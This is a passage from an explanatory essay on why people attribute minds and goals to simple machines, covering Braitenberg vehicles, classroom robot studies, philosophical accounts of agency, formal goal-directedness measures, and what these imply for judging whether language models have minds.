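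A Didabot has one rule, which its designers intended for avoiding obstacles. When a sensor on one side responds, the robot turns toward the other side. When several Didabots drive around an arena scattered with polystyrene cubes, most of the cubes end up in a few heaps within about 20 minutes, and the rest lie along the walls.

The heaps form because the robots' sensors point to the sides. A robot cannot detect a cube directly in front of it, so it pushes the cube along. When another cube comes within range of a side sensor, the robot turns away and leaves the first cube next to the second. Two cubes together are more likely than one to stop the next robot, so a small heap tends to grow even though nothing changes in the robots.

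An onlooker who says that the robots are gathering cubes into heaps is correctly describing what happens. But saying that they are looking for cubes, or know what a heap is, credits them with machinery they don't have. The two descriptions lead to different predictions. If the robots were looking for cubes, moving their sensors to the front should help them find some. Instead, the robots stop forming heaps, because they can now detect the cubes ahead and mostly avoid them.

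Pfeifer and Scheier give an even simpler example, a pair of mechanical legs built at Cornell University that walks down a gentle slope with no motor or electronics. Gravity and the shape of the legs produce the walk, yet it looks very human. Pfeifer and Scheier expect observers to be tempted to think that something inside controls it. They are probably right, but like Braitenberg they are predicting what observers would think, and neither the Didabot example nor this one includes what real observers said.

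### Students and a robot with three rules

Motz, Goldstein and Smith (2012), in *Understanding Behaviour from the Ground Up*, recorded what students said about a robot. They taught a two-week unit on robots to an introductory psychology class of 25 students, 20 of whom agreed to have their work analysed. On the first day, the students watched a Lego robot named SAM (Slightly Autonomous Machine) move around an arena with boxes and a patch of bright light, without knowing anything about its program. They called out what "he" was doing, and the teachers wrote a list on the board that included frustration, exploring, afraid of the dark, confused, liking and happy.

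SAM's program had three rules. By default, the robot drove forward for up to three seconds and then turned gently for up to eight. If either of its two touch sensors hit something, it backed up and turned away for up to three seconds. If its light sensor read above a threshold, it drove forward at full speed and played a jingle until the reading fell.

With the rules known, one can compare the students' descriptions with them:

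| What students said | Nearest rule | What the program lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Drive forward, then turn | A record of where SAM has been |
| Frustrated | Back up and turn after a touch | A count of earlier collisions |
| Happy, or liking the light | Full speed and a jingle in bright light | A mood that outlasts the light |
| Afraid of the dark | None | Any response to darkness |
| "He likes to hide behind boxes" | None | Any attraction to boxes |

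"Exploring" is a fair summary of the default rule. "Likes to hide behind boxes" is backwards, since the only rule about boxes makes SAM back away from them. SAM may have stayed behind a box because it kept bumping into it or because the box blocked the light.

The demonstration encouraged psychological language. SAM had large round "eyes" that served only to make it look more like a creature, and the jingle in bright light must have made "happy" an easy guess. The students also called out in front of one another, so one student's "afraid" could have prompted the next student's "confused". The list shows that a class readily produces such words, but not how many students would have chosen them on their own.

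On the second day the teachers revealed the rules and discussed Braitenberg's vehicles. On the third, teams of four or five built their own robots, all running SAM's program. Some seemed smart and others dumb, although only their bodies differed, in how they moved and where their sensors were. In the second week, after lectures on how simple rules can produce group behaviour in rat pups and caterpillars, the robots competed to collect ping-pong balls. The fastest, which had very large wheels, did badly because it lacked the sensors to avoid obstacles.

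Motz and colleagues report that the students' written explanations became more sophisticated. After the first week, one student wrote that behaviour comes from "mental processes – including thoughts and feelings". After the second, the student pointed out that the robots had behaved differently despite running the same program. In the exam, the student wrote that seemingly intelligent behaviour "does not need central direction".

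This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that revealing the rules caused the change. The students had already learned SAM's rules and built their own robots by the first quiz, yet this student was still explaining behaviour by thoughts and feelings. The improvement came after another week of lectures and the contest. There was no control group, so it could also have come from two weeks of ordinary psychology lessons. Motz and colleagues quote three students they consider representative and do not count how many of the 20 changed.

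The students also had reason to write what their teachers wanted, because their answers counted towards their grades. The preferred answer was fairly obvious, since the quiz asked whether we can "just study minds" or have to study "minds in bodies". A student could have learned to give a mechanical explanation in an exam and still thought of SAM as before.

One exam answer suggests that students kept using such words after the lesson. The student recalled that the class had described the robots they built as timid, curious and stubborn, "even though the robots had no means by which to feel such things". The students had built these robots and knew the program, so they were presumably using the words as convenient descriptions. Before the disclosure, they could have been using the same words either in that way or to express a sincere belief about what SAM felt.

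### Asking observers what is inside

The Swarthmore College exercise comes closer to testing Braitenberg's claim, because students record the words observers use separately from what observers believe about the machinery. The observers watch three simulated robots for at least five minutes and describe what the robots are doing. The student then reports whether the observers used words such as "likes" and "wants", whether they assumed the robots had "more elaborate control mechanisms than are actually present", and whether they thought the robots were intelligent.

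All three robots run the same program, a version of the aggressive Vehicle 2b that also backs away when it is stuck. Two of them carry light bulbs on their backs, and there is a small lamp in one corner, so a robot may follow another robot or leave it for the lamp. An observer who says that one robot is following another may well be right. An observer who says that it recognises the other robot is crediting it with an ability it doesn't have, since it would turn towards any bulb. And an observer who thinks the three have different personalities has missed that they differ only in their bulbs and positions.

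The exercise sheet gives no results, and results from these robots alone could mislead. The robots have so few parts that even random guesses about their complexity would mostly be too high. A fair test would include some complex machines, such as a robot that stores a map but drives in a straight line. If people overestimated the simple robots and underestimated the complex ones, they would be poor at judging complexity but would have no general tendency to exaggerate it. The observers should also choose from a list of possible parts, because "it knows where the light is" could mean a stored map or merely a working sensor.

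Rosenkind (2015), in *Creating Believable, Emergent Behaviour in Virtual Agents, Using a 'Synthetic Psychology' Approach*, asked players of a computer game to rate how believable its enemies were and to describe their behaviour in their own words. The enemies ran on increasingly complex controllers adapted from Braitenberg's vehicles. Rosenkind sorted the descriptions into categories and compared them with an analysis of each controller, to see how far the players' reactions matched what the designer had intended.

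Rosenkind concluded that analysing the wiring can reveal the range of behaviour a character can produce, but that labelling its effect on players also requires observing them. This usefully corrects Braitenberg, who supplied both the wiring and the onlooker's words. The thesis is less informative about over-attribution, because Rosenkind was looking for characters that lead players to suspend disbelief, and a player who says that an enemy is hunting them may just be playing along with the game.

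### Striking a toy called Frank

How people treat a machine may also reveal what they think of it. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to strike a small vibrating toy and measured how much they hesitated. People with more empathic concern, the tendency to feel for others in trouble, hesitated more, and the link was stronger when the toy came with a story.

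Kate Darling described the result more vividly in an interview with Lalji (2015), *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*. She said that highly empathic people "didn't much care about the object when it was just an object", but that giving it the name Frank and a backstory had a huge effect on them. The paper concludes more cautiously that stories "may positively influence" people's empathic responses.

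A name and a story don't change the toy's mechanism, so any difference they make must come from how people think about the toy. But people can hesitate to strike Frank without believing that it can feel. They may not want to break the experimenters' property or be watched doing it. Neither reason easily explains why the story mattered more to empathic people, but absorption in the story does. An empathic reader may hesitate to tear up a photograph of a character they have grown fond of. Hesitation is therefore reasonable evidence that people care about the toy in some way, but it is a poor guide to what they think is inside it.

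### The same movement with a different origin

Telling people where a movement comes from can change how they see it even when the movement stays the same. In *The shaping of social perception by stimulus and knowledge cues*, Cross, Ramsey and colleagues (2016) showed people five-second videos of a human or robot figure doing things such as slicing a pear or playing the drums. Beforehand, the participants watched a ten-minute documentary, made for the experiment, about motion capture, in which sensors record a real person's movements, and computer animation, in which a program fills in the movement between set positions. A caption before each group of videos then said which technique had supposedly produced them, though all the videos were computer-animated.

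Participants rated the videos for how smooth the movement was and how much they liked it. They gave higher ratings when they thought the movement came from a real person (p < 0.001), but the figure's appearance made no detectable difference. The effect was small, with all averages within half a point of one another on an eight-point scale. A programming error also mixed the two ratings together, so nobody can tell whether the belief made the movement look smoother or only made people like it more.

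Cross and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. Some areas involved in seeing faces and thinking about other minds were more active when people believed the movement was human. But the differences were not statistically significant after the usual correction for testing many brain areas at once, and the researchers say the results need to be replicated. They excluded six people who suspected that the videos were all the same, which left only 23 participants and means the findings apply to people who accepted the story.

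The experiment doesn't measure over-attribution directly, because none of its questions were about whether the figure had a mind. People were also told who had produced the movement but not how the figure worked, which is closer to learning that Heider planned the triangle's path than to seeing a diagram of Vehicle 2a.

Cross and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that came closer to telling participants how a machine worked. Stenzel and colleagues had people share a task with a humanoid robot. Participants were more likely to take the robot's actions into account if they believed it ran on a biologically inspired neural network than if they believed it ran on an ordinary computer program. Not every study has found such effects. When Press and colleagues asked people to imitate hand movements, the hand's appearance and motion mattered more than what people had been told about it.

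### What disclosure changes

There is strong evidence that people use psychological words for simple machines, but it is harder to find evidence that they are wrong to do so, because people use these words even when they fully understand the mechanism. Walter knew the circuit when he wrote about Narcissus, and Motz's students described robots they had built as stubborn. Such words can also be accurate, as when viewers of simulated agents correctly picked out the ones that were fleeing or gathering food. Counting the psychological words in a description therefore doesn't measure over-attribution.

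Braitenberg's claim about the machinery people imagine inside a machine remains plausible but poorly tested. The class that watched SAM gives it some support, since fear of the dark and a liking for hiding places would require rules that SAM didn't have. But the students were describing behaviour, and Motz and colleagues do not report what parts the students thought were inside. Darling's experiment makes it likely that a story can lead some people to be gentler with a toy, but it doesn't show that they overestimated the toy.

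Telling people how a machine is wired probably has its greatest effect on how they explain its behavior when asked. Once students know SAM's three rules, they can say why it backed away from a box, and they have less reason to think it was afraid. It matters more whether the rules also change what they expect SAM to do, but nobody in Motz's class had to make a prediction. A better experiment would show SAM to two groups, reveal the rules to only one, and ask everyone what SAM will do when a box stands in its path with a bright lamp shining over the top. Students who really think SAM likes hiding places should expect it to settle behind the box, while those who understand the rules should expect it to drive into the box at full speed, playing its jingle.

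## Whether it is false, useful or true to call a vehicle afraid

Philosophers disagree about whether Vehicle 2a is afraid of the lamp, even though they agree about how it is wired. Measuring the vehicle again is unlikely to settle the question, because they disagree about what must be true of something for the word "afraid" to apply. Some think the description is false, some think it mixes up the observer and the machine, some accept it if it predicts the vehicle's behavior well, and a few would call something close to it literally true.

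### Nothing inside that is fear

One view is that calling Vehicle 2a afraid is false, because the vehicle contains two sensors, two wires and two motors but no fear. The American philosopher John Searle gave this view its best-known form. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he compared a thirsty person with a "thirsty" lawn. Only the person wants water, and Searle called descriptions like the lawn's "as-if". His main argument was that if as-if descriptions counted as true, everything would have a mind, since even water running down a hill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom.

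Searle's case is stronger because a vehicle said to love light and one said to fear the dark move identically. If one of them really were afraid, there should be a fact about which one it is, and nobody can find such a fact in the circuit.

The fact that the vehicle contains only wires isn't enough to show that it has no fear. A neuroscientist who examines a rat's brain finds only cells, and she connects some of them with fear because they respond to threats and make the rat freeze. Searle also argued that brains cause consciousness and simple machines don't. This is a strong reason to doubt that the vehicle feels anything, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has a goal.

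In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett separates the question of whether "it wants food" is true from the question of whether there are such items as desires. It can be true that a person limps, for example, even though the limp is not an object that a surgeon could take out.

Biologists often use as-if descriptions. Barrett (2011), in *Beyond the Brain*, gives the example of a male frog that calls all night because he "wants" a mate. This is harmless if it just means that natural selection favoured males that call. It becomes a mistake when someone assumes, without evidence, that a humanlike wish makes the frog call tonight. Likewise, "Vehicle 2a wants to get away" is harmless as shorthand for what its wires do.

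### The observer's words and the machine's wires

Herbert Simon gave an early example of this view in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). He described an ant whose path across a beach is crooked more because of the beach than because of the ant. Simon suggested that people's behaviour also looks complicated largely because their surroundings are complicated.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built robots that moved around without a central map or plan. He concluded from this work, in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), that intelligence is "in the eye of the observer". The computer scientist William Clancey argued that when an observer explains a robot's behaviour by what it knows, that knowledge is part of the observer's theory about the robot in its surroundings and need not be stored inside the robot. He called this the frame of reference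 problem.

Pfeifer and Scheier, who described the robots that seem to tidy up, divided the problem into three parts, and all three apply to Vehicle 2a:

- The observer sees a lamp, a room and a retreat, but the vehicle has only two sensor readings to work with.
- The retreat isn't in the wires. It results from the wires, the wheels and the position of the lamp together, and in an evenly lit room the same vehicle would drive straight.
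- A winding path among several lamps is no evidence of complicated wiring.

This is good advice about where to look for the causes of behaviour, but it doesn't show that the observer's description is false. Bennett holds that how an animal would move in various surroundings is part of what wanting is, as well as evidence of it. If he is right, "afraid of the lamp" isn't false just because it describes a vehicle together with a lamp. Calling a lion a predator also describes it in relation to other animals, such as zebras, and that doesn't make it a predator only in the eye of the observer.

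### Predicting a vehicle by what it wants

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

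Sometimes only the intentional stance is practical. In Dennett's essay "True Believers", a Martian who knows all of physics competes with an ordinary human to predict where people will go. The human's success would look miraculous to anyone without the intentional stance, according to a passage quoted on Lancaster University's page *The intentional stance*. A person who means to be home for dinner will take another road if the first is closed, so a prediction based on that intention still holds after disturbances that would upset a physical calculation.

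Critics asked whether the beliefs are really there or only convenient fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Each shows five black bars spoiled by some random dots. Sending any such picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can instead send "five bars" and a list of the mistakes. Ten bits can identify one dot among 900, so the list takes 90 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the list saves nothing and the bars have disappeared. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He calls this view of beliefs "mild realism" and compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can touch but physicists have good reason to use.

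"It keeps away from lamps" passes this test for Vehicle 2a, since it would shorten a second-by-second record of the vehicle's path. The wiring diagram shortens the record much more, but Dennett allows that some descriptions of a pattern are more efficient than others.

Many other things also pass this test, including the thermostat, which he was happy to treat as wanting the room warmer. Bennett thinks this is too generous and proposes a "unity condition", under which talk of wanting is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one rule linking the chemical to the movement covers every case, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. An animal that digs, chases, waits or climbs, depending on where it can get food, meets the condition because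 those movements have nothing in common except that they tend to end in a meal.

Vehicle 2a isn't afraid by this condition, because one rule linking each sensor to its wheel covers everything it does. A vehicle that drove away when the floor was clear, moved behind a box when one was near and stood still when cornered would have a better claim to being afraid. Bennett's condition is an improvement because it explains why people accept that dogs want things but resist saying the same of thermostats. It also makes wanting a matter of degree, which seems right for machines that a builder can improve one part at a time.

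*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) claims that the usefulness of ascribing agency is at least good evidence of real agency, which is more cautious than claiming that a useful description must be true. For Vehicle 2a that evidence is slight, because anyone with the wiring diagram can predict the vehicle better without mentioning fear.

### Agency in a minimal sense

Some researchers go further and say that very simple systems really are agents. Bacteria have no nerve cells, yet they swim towards food and away from poison, and it is hard to say where between bacteria and people acting for a goal suddenly began. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) adopts a deliberately weak definition, under which any goal is enough and all living organisms are agents. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), others have applied the word to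 thermostats and guided torpedoes.

The obvious reply is that a bacterium, unlike a vehicle, has something to lose. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose goal comes from a designer, with a living system, whose most basic goal is to keep itself going. Vehicle 2a would retreat from a lamp just as readily if the lamp charged its battery. Grey Walter's tortoise comes closer to a living system, because it was meant to seek its charger when its battery ran low.

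Other recent definitions also exclude the simplest machines. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) rules out thermostats because they only compare the temperature with a setting, and Vehicle 2a doesn't even have a setting. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test of how far a system functions as if it had intentions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces the test's scale for purpose, whose lowest level is for systems that represent no goal and merely react.

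Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, offer a test that one can apply to Braitenberg's vehicles in order. They sort systems by how they process their inputs:

| Class | What the system does with an input | Vehicles that seem to belong |
|---|---|---|
| I | Scales or shifts it, with no memory | 2a, 2b, 3a and 3b |
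| II | Transforms it irreversibly or combines it with stored states, by fixed rules | 4 and 5 |
| III | Changes its own rules as a result of its activity | 7 onwards |

In Vehicle 2a, a wheel speed of 8 cm/s always comes from a sensor reading of 0.8. In the example of Vehicle 4a, the same speed could come from a reading of 0.4 or 0.6, so the speed alone doesn't reveal the input. Only a vehicle with mnemotrix, whose connections strengthen with use, meets the condition Kagan and colleagues consider necessary for agency, and they don't think it is sufficient. Their classes are less clear-cut than the table suggests. They put "classical on/off" thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers normally use the two names for the same kind of device.

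A vehicle could count as a minimal agent without being afraid, since an agent can also avoid something out of disgust, habit or politeness. Fear in animals usually includes a state that outlasts the threat and prepares several different responses, and Vehicle 2a has no state that does either. It is literally true that the vehicle avoids bright light, but it is afraid only if fear is nothing more than avoidance, and few people use the word that way.

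### Two ways to read Braitenberg

Readers can take *Vehicles* as a warning against inferring emotions from a machine's behavior. If two wires are enough to make an onlooker call a vehicle a "coward", then someone who sees a robot dart away from a hand and says it is frightened has learned very little about the robot.

They can also take it as a suggestion about people. Shalizi draws this from the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. If building a mechanism is easier than working out how nature's works, perhaps nature's isn't "insuperably complicated" either. Human fear might then consist of parts each as simple as Vehicle 2a's wiring, joined to others that associate and predict. With some mnemotrix added, 2a might start to retreat from a bell that used to ring just before someone switched on the lamp.

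Barrett describes a real case that also allows opposite conclusions. Santino, a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo, collected stones in the morning and later threw them at visitors. The researcher who reported this concluded that chimpanzees probably have an inner world like ours. Barrett doubts this and adds that if a brain a third the size of ours can plan ahead, we could just as well conclude that human planning is less special than we suppose.

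The two readings of Braitenberg are compatible, but they need different evidence. The vehicles are enough to support the warning, which requires only that a simple mechanism can produce the behaviour. The suggestion about people requires evidence that human fear is built this way, which studying a vehicle cannot provide. Braitenberg seems to have cared more about the suggestion than the warning, since he wanted the problem of mind to dissolve.

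### Testing what Vehicle 3a wants

If these disputes are partly about prediction, experiments can help. Vehicle 3a, described as loving the lamp, is a good subject because "it wants to be near the lamp" sounds natural. Its wheels run at 10 cm/s in the dark, and each slows as the sensor on its own side detects more light. In this example, the sensors detect only light from in front.

| Change | What one would expect if it wanted to be near the lamp | What the wiring makes it do |
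|---|---|---|
| Move the lamp to the front left (readings 0.6 and 0.4) | It follows the lamp | Wheels at 4 and 6 cm/s, so it turns left and follows |
| Move the lamp directly behind it | It turns round | Both readings are 0, so it drives away at 10 cm/s |
| Put a sheet of glass in front of the lamp | It goes round the glass | It pushes against the glass |
| Put up a wall that blocks all the light | It looks for a way round | Both readings are 0, so it hits the wall at 10 cm/s |
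| Put up a wall with light spilling round the left end (readings 0.2 and 0.1) | It goes round the left end | Wheels at 8 and 9 cm/s, so it curves left, towards the end of the wall |
| Hide the lamp and show its reflection in a mirror | It may be fooled once or twice | It drives to the mirror every time |

Saying that the vehicle wants the lamp predicts its behaviour correctly when the lamp moves within view, and when the light happens to lead it round a wall. The prediction fails when reaching the lamp would require the vehicle to leave the light for a while or remember where the lamp was. The most striking failure occurs when a wall blocks the lamp, because the vehicle speeds up just as it stops detecting the lamp it is supposed to love.

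A defender of the description could repair it by saying that the vehicle wants to be near the lamp but believes the lamp is behind the mirror, never learns from disappointment, and forgets anything it can't see. Or the defender could say that the vehicle only ever wanted a reading of 1 on both sensors, but then it should turn round when the lamp is behind it, and it doesn't. Each repair copies another piece of the wiring into the list of beliefs and wants, until the description is no simpler than the wiring diagram.

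Describing a vehicle by what it wants does have one advantage. "It heads for lamps" is also true of Vehicle 2b, whose wiring is quite different. Someone who only needs to predict which vehicles in a mixed roomful will end up near the lamp may do better with the goal than with the wiring diagrams.

### The robot that shoots at blue

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) illustrates this kind of failure. A robot moves forward, sweeps the room with a camera and fires a laser at anything whose blue value passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say that its purpose is to eliminate blue objects.

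Then someone puts the robot in a room where a grey projector displays a blue hologram. On every visit, the robot fires through the hologram and ignores the projector. Next, someone fits a lens that inverts the colours, so that yellow things look blue to the camera. The robot starts shooting at yellow things, and doesn't resist the lens or correct for it.

Alexander also imagines giving the robot a separate module with human intelligence that can learn about the robot only by watching it. The module decides that its mission is to destroy blue, and is horrified to find itself shooting at yellow after the lens goes on, although the firing program hasn't changed. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it carries out a routine and isn't trying to bring anything about. If anyone wanted to destroy blue things, it was whoever commissioned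 the program. He thinks a more elaborate goal, with exceptions for holograms and lenses, would only be a description fitted to the robot's observed behavior. Alexander wrote the story to introduce the possibility that people make the same mistake when they infer goals from their own routines.

A reader, Wei Dai, reasonably objected that another robot could behave just like Alexander's and still contain a goal and a prediction. It would represent the world as a grid of coloured cells, predict that a blue cell will change colour if shot, and prefer worlds with fewer blue cells. So the hologram example doesn't prove that Alexander's robot lacks a goal, because the robot might have one and be badly wrong about the world. To find out, someone would have to read the program or look for a situation in which the two robots act differently.

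### Agent or device

Several researchers have tried to replace such arguments with a calculation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a path: it was produced by a "device", which follows rules linking what it senses to what it does, or by an "agent", which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. The paper gives the two explanations equal odds at the start, then uses Bayes' rule to see which one makes the observed path more probable.

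They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
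| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

They also tested a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall. It could be described as wanting to avoid walls, but "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains its behavior better, and the calculation strongly favored classifying it as a device. They place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. A network that plays the board game Go can be purely reactive and still be much easier to describe by its goal, because the alternative description is a huge list of numbers.

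Vehicle 3a should also be near the knife edge, because its rule and its goal each take one line to state. In this grid, though, it would probably count as an agent, because the devices that Orseau and colleagues considered sense only the square in front of them. None can steer towards something across the room, so a goal is the only good explanation for a path that leads straight to a distant balloon. The calculation leaves out a simple mechanism, as does a viewer who never thinks of a wire that steers towards light.

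The result also depends on which possible agents are considered. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The method classified it as an agent if the possible agents included ones that could change goals, and otherwise as a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability.

### Agents that would have acted differently

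Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three. There is cheese on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice were so bad that the mouse slipped three times out of four, going right would succeed only 30% of the time, and a mouse that had had a chance to learn about the ice should set off to the left. If it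 does, it chooses its direction partly because of how that direction affects its chance of getting the cheese.

One can do the same to Vehicle 3a by swapping its drive belts, so that each motor turns the opposite wheel. The vehicle now turns away from the lamp and keeps doing so until the battery runs out. By this definition it isn't an agent. Nor is a thermostat, which keeps switching on the heater when the room is cold even if someone has converted the heater into a cooler.

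Kenton and colleagues add that the answer changes if we include the process that made the system. A designer who knew about the converted heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designer together do adapt. The same is true of Vehicle 3a and its builder, who would have crossed the wires. The builder of Vehicle 6 doesn't have to understand the problem. If only vehicles that reach the lamp get copied, copies whose wires were crossed by accident will gradually replace the others, although no single vehicle adapts. This fits Alexander's remark that the goal of destroying blue belonged to the robot's makers.

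*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition but also requires an agent to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. None of the early vehicles does this. Vehicle 13, which predicts what comes next, is the first that clearly might.

### Scoring a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They take a possible goal, work out how a system pursuing it with some degree of competence would behave, and measure how much better this predicts the real system's choices than random guessing. For a choice between two directions, the score runs from 0 to 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69.

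At a fork with a lamp on one side, Vehicle 3a, the lover, turns towards the lamp every time, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching lamps. Vehicle 2a, the coward, turns away every time and gets the same score, because the measure counts perfect avoidance as just as goal-directed as perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign would distinguish the two.

The mirror makes the score more informative. Suppose that in half the trials, chosen at random, the lamp is out of sight on one side and its reflection is visible on the other. Vehicle 3a always goes towards the light it detects, so it reaches the lamp only half the time. Its score for reaching the lamp falls to 0, while its score for heading towards visible light stays at 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like this might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that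 to later work. They also warn that the score depends on which goals the researcher thinks to try.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no experiment can test every version of a goal, because one can always make the goal more specific. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that scores of goal-directedness measure only how well a model fits a system and can't be objective.

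They think looking inside doesn't solve the problem either, because many different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a program that examined the trained networks' connection strengths couldn't identify which task each had learned. This is discouraging for this way of reading a network, but it has little bearing on Vehicle 3a, whose two wires are easy to trace. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with tests of the agents' internals, which seems sensible when neither is enough alone.

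### A goal for every machine

McGregor and colleagues show mathematically that the intentional stance never fails completely. However a system with inputs and outputs behaves, its behaviour is the best possible for some combination of a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. The combination may be trivial, and the beliefs may be wildly false. If the system is deterministic, some combination makes its behaviour the only best choice. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the full mathematics.

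Vehicle 3a pressing against the glass is therefore perfectly rational if we attribute to it the belief that it lives in a world where pushing towards light always helps. Rational-looking behaviour can't pick out the real agents, since even a stone's behaviour qualifies. This isn't a problem for McGregor and colleagues, who want to know in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent, whether or not it is one.

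Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, set a stricter test. A system's internal states must be consistently interpretable as beliefs that it revises as information comes in, and it must act well given those beliefs. Vehicle 3a has no internal state that outlasts its current readings. At most, one could credit it with a belief about the light that it forms anew at every moment, and the word "belief" then adds little. A Vehicle 5 that can still respond to a bell a minute after it rang is a more interesting case.

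Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making some choices. They require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its actions to that goal. Applying these conditions means choosing where the boundary runs, which causes to consider, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has a goal if we count setting it to 20° as one.

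Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not an objective feature of the system. But a property can be relative and still be objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are objective once the reference frame is specified. Whether Vehicle 3a is an agent may likewise have an objective answer once the system is specified. Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the vehicle on its own but includes the vehicle together with a builder who notices the swapped belts and rewires it.

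## What the film and the vehicles imply about language models

Language models are neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training they can hold a conversation, and the result is a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. People who doubt that chatbots have minds sometimes appeal to demonstrations like the film and the vehicles. Their argument goes roughly like this:

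1. People ascribe minds to shapes and simple mechanisms that have none.
2. So the impression that something has a mind is weak evidence that it has one.
3. So the impression that a chatbot has a mind is weak evidence that it has one.
4. So the chatbot has no mind and no goals.

The argument is roughly right up to its conclusion. The film and the vehicles support its opening claim less firmly than people tend to assume, because calling a triangle angry is different from believing that it is. But people describe very simple things in mental terms, and some of these impressions are hard to suppress, so a chatbot might well seem to have a mind whether or not it had one.

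Weak evidence that a chatbot has beliefs and goals isn't evidence that it lacks them. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot has beliefs and goals. Suppose also that a chatbot with beliefs and goals would seem to have a mind 95% of the time, and one without them 90% of the time. If the chatbot does seem to have a mind, Bayes' rule raises the probability from 20% to about 21%. To bring it close to zero, this person would need other evidence, such as facts about what is inside the chatbot.

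### When the cue is conversation

A shape looks alive because of how it moves. A chatbot gives different cues, such as fluent sentences, relevant answers and the word "I". *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people rely on the rule of thumb that anything that responds in fluent language has a mind. The rule worked well while only humans could respond that way.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) cite the 1944 film as a classic case of people attributing agency to something minimal, and chatbots as a particularly striking modern one. They call the conversational version "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and think it can persist in people who know they are talking to a computer.

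The comparison with clouds is a little unfair, because someone talking to a chatbot can keep testing their impression of it, while someone who sees a face in a cloud can't ask it anything. Freire and colleagues point out that Descartes considered appropriate replies in endlessly varied circumstances the only reliable outward sign of thought, and believed no machine could produce them. A dot's change of direction would hardly have met that standard.

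ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, conversed with people as today's language models do, but its mechanism was simple and fully known, like those of the vehicles. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and used a fixed script to turn them into a reply, often a question a psychotherapist might ask. Some users nevertheless credited it with understanding, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect.

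Knowing how ELIZA worked gives much better grounds for denying it a mind than knowing that it fooled people. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines several views of what consciousness requires and applies them to different systems. The probability that ELIZA was conscious started at one in six and fell under every view, to 3% under the most favourable. A commenter on Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they’re talking about on A.I. consciousness* who says they worked on the project reports that the evidence also counts against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but less strongly than it does for ELIZA.

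In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ELIZA shouldn't make us distrust our impressions of current models. They think people's considered judgements about what has a mind are right well over 99% of the time. They say the illusion that ELIZA had a mind faded quickly, while the impression that current models understand questions has held up through much longer and more varied conversations.

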